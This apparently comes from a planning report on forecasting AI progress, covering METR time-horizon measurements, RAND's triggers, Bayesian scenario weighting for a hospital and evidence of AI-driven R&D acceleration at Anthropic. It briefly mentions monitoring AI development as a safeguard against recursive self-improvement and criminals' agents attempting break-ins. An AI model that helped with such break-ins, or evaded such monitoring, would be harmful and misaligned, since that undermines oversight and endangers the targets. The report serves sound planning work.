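METR's estimates became less reliable just as they became most relevant to a 40-hour threshold. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of about 16 hours. It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model could do too many of the hardest tasks for METR to find its limit. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

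The dashboard also has gaps, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some models. A planner therefore can't treat the lack of a new record as evidence that progress has slowed.

A change in the test can also set off a trigger. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour threshold even though the model had not changed. A trigger should therefore specify the version of the test, and its owner should recalculate the threshold when the test changes.

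In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check, but were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

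The new tasks let METR track stronger models, but a single number in hours now describes those models less well. The hospital's agents would have to judge which unusual referrals are urgent, so the tasks that need judgement are probably the better signpost for the hospital.

### RAND's two triggers

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed two triggers for AI policy. The first was AI completing multi-week software projects without help, and the second was AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

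The evidence on several-week projects is mixed. In June the Government Office for Science saw early signs that time horizons could extend to weeks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, extrapolated from a capability index, that the best available models have time horizons of 30 to 40 hours. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, which is only one or two doublings more.

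Results from ordinary work are lower. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, but under human direction. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

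The first trigger is therefore close to being met. AI may already have met it for projects with a precise specification and an automatic check, but it has not done so for typical projects. RAND's wording doesn't specify whether success on the first kind of project is enough, or how often AI has to succeed.

The second trigger is harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure how much research AI has automated. Suppose a researcher's week has eight half-hour tasks and two 18-hour tasks, and AI does all the short ones. AI has then automated 80% of the tasks but only 10% of the hours. Success rates also vary by type of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, so AI is above RAND's threshold on some work and below it on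 the rest.

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but this doesn't show that AI does 80% of the research there. METR found that staff mostly used AI as an assistant. On that evidence, AI speeds up more than half of the research but does not yet carry out half of it alone.

A randomised trial gives planners a clearer number to follow. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But METR could repeat it for each new model, and a company could not easily game the result.

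### Changing the weights

An observation should raise the weight of the scenarios in which it was likely and lower the weight of the others. To calculate the new weights with Bayes' rule, planners multiply each scenario's weight by the chance of the observation in that scenario, then divide each result by the sum of the results so that the new weights add up to 100%.

The hospital plans to run its referral test next December, and its first adviser estimates how likely an agent is to pass at each speed of progress. (These figures are invented.)

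| AI progress | Weight before | Chance of a pass | Weight × chance | Weight after a pass | Weight after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 6% | 39% |
| Continues | 50% | 40% | 20% | 47% | 52% |
| Takes off | 25% | 80% | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | – | 42.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the earlier estimates of 5%, 35% and 90% for reaching the hospital's milestone by 2030, a pass raises the overall chance from 41% to 59%, and a fail lowers it to 28%. The £4m safeguard was worth buying if the overall chance was above 40%, so the hospital would buy it after a pass but not after a fail. If the chance of a pass had been the same at every speed, the result would not have changed the weights, and the test would have been a waste of money.

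The adviser must not count the same evidence twice. In November 2026, one METR report about Anthropic prompted dozens of articles and several new forecasts. If the adviser counted a second account of the same test as a second passed test, the weight on a take-off would rise from 47% to 66% without any new evidence.

The rule also can't show that a scenario is missing. Suppose Parliament bans AI agents from reading medical records, and the adviser had thought this 1% likely in all three scenarios. The three weights don't change, even though none of the scenarios now describes the hospital's situation. When something happens that was very unlikely in every scenario, that is a reason to rewrite the set.

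### False alarms

METR's May reading caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argued that passing a test with a 50% bar is weak evidence of reliability, and that the tasks cover only software. These are good reasons not to hand the referral service to an agent, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI was improving, because results on a test with the same bar had been much lower a year before.

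Naam makes a similar case with data from real work. At OpenAI, agents handled research tasks of about 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, after Naam adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes at the same success rate. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 15 months on the fast trend, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

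The same company's data can therefore look alarming or reassuring. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, while the task length at which its agents are 80% reliable remained very short. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would keep that length short. The hospital should decide which success rate matters for each use before it looks at the results, because it can't use a triage agent that fails on one referral in five, while a criminal's agent is a serious threat even if only one in five of its break-in attempts succeeds.

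### Signals from inside AI companies

The earliest signs of a take-off would probably appear inside the companies that develop AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration of Anthropic's progress from 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Anyone who tracked only public models would have seen a weaker signal, and seen it later.

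Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes a trigger that Anthropic set for itself, the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Before reaching that point, Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all activity in its AI development. In August it judged that it had not reached the trigger. METR later concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

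METR's best estimate was about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so nobody can be sure whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A better trigger would specify what to do when the range includes the threshold. The safeguards have to be ready when Anthropic reaches the threshold, so it also needs an earlier trigger, perhaps at 1.5 times, for starting work on them. The company also both measures the signpost and bears the burden of acting on it, which gives it a reason to read doubtful evidence as reassuring.

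Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators like METR still get access only at the companies' discretion.

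Access would not make every internal signal useful. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to adopt standard measures of how far AI automates their research. They doubt that any company will publish these measures if its rivals don't, so they suggest industry commitments or agreements with governments.

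A hospital can't inspect a laboratory, but its contract could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice before changing the model behind its agents, along with the new model's test results.

### How often to revise

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. On the fast trend, the time horizon doubles every quarter and so grows 16-fold in a year. The time between reviews adds to the time a response takes. If an organisation needs nine months to respond and must be ready when the time horizon reaches 40 hours, annual checks might force it to act on a reading of 19 minutes, whereas quarterly checks would let it wait for a reading of 2.5 hours.

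The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The AI Futures Project moves faster. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to revise their forecasts every quarter, and new ones followed in August and November. A few forecasters can change a date in an afternoon, while a large group needs months to agree on a text. But the April revision also shows a drawback of speed, since part of the change came from METR's new set of tasks and not from new models.

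Planners also need some stability. The Government Office for Science wants all departments to use its scenarios as a shared baseline. If the set changed every quarter, a department could not compare a plan it tested in January with one from June, and officials might stop taking any edition seriously. The office tried to make its set last by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of following particular models, but it still had to replace its first set.

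An organisation can revise some parts of its scenario work more often than others. The hospital could check its signposts every month, its weights every quarter and its scenarios once a year, or sooner if something happens that none of the scenarios allows for. It should number each edition and record which one it used to test a plan. When a new edition appears, the hospital only needs to retest the decisions it can still change.

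Frequent updates do the most harm to a plan that suits only one date. Zvi considers a plan bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. The hospital might train its emergency team now, because it would need one on either timetable, and keep its right to renew the clerks' contracts until an agent has passed the test.
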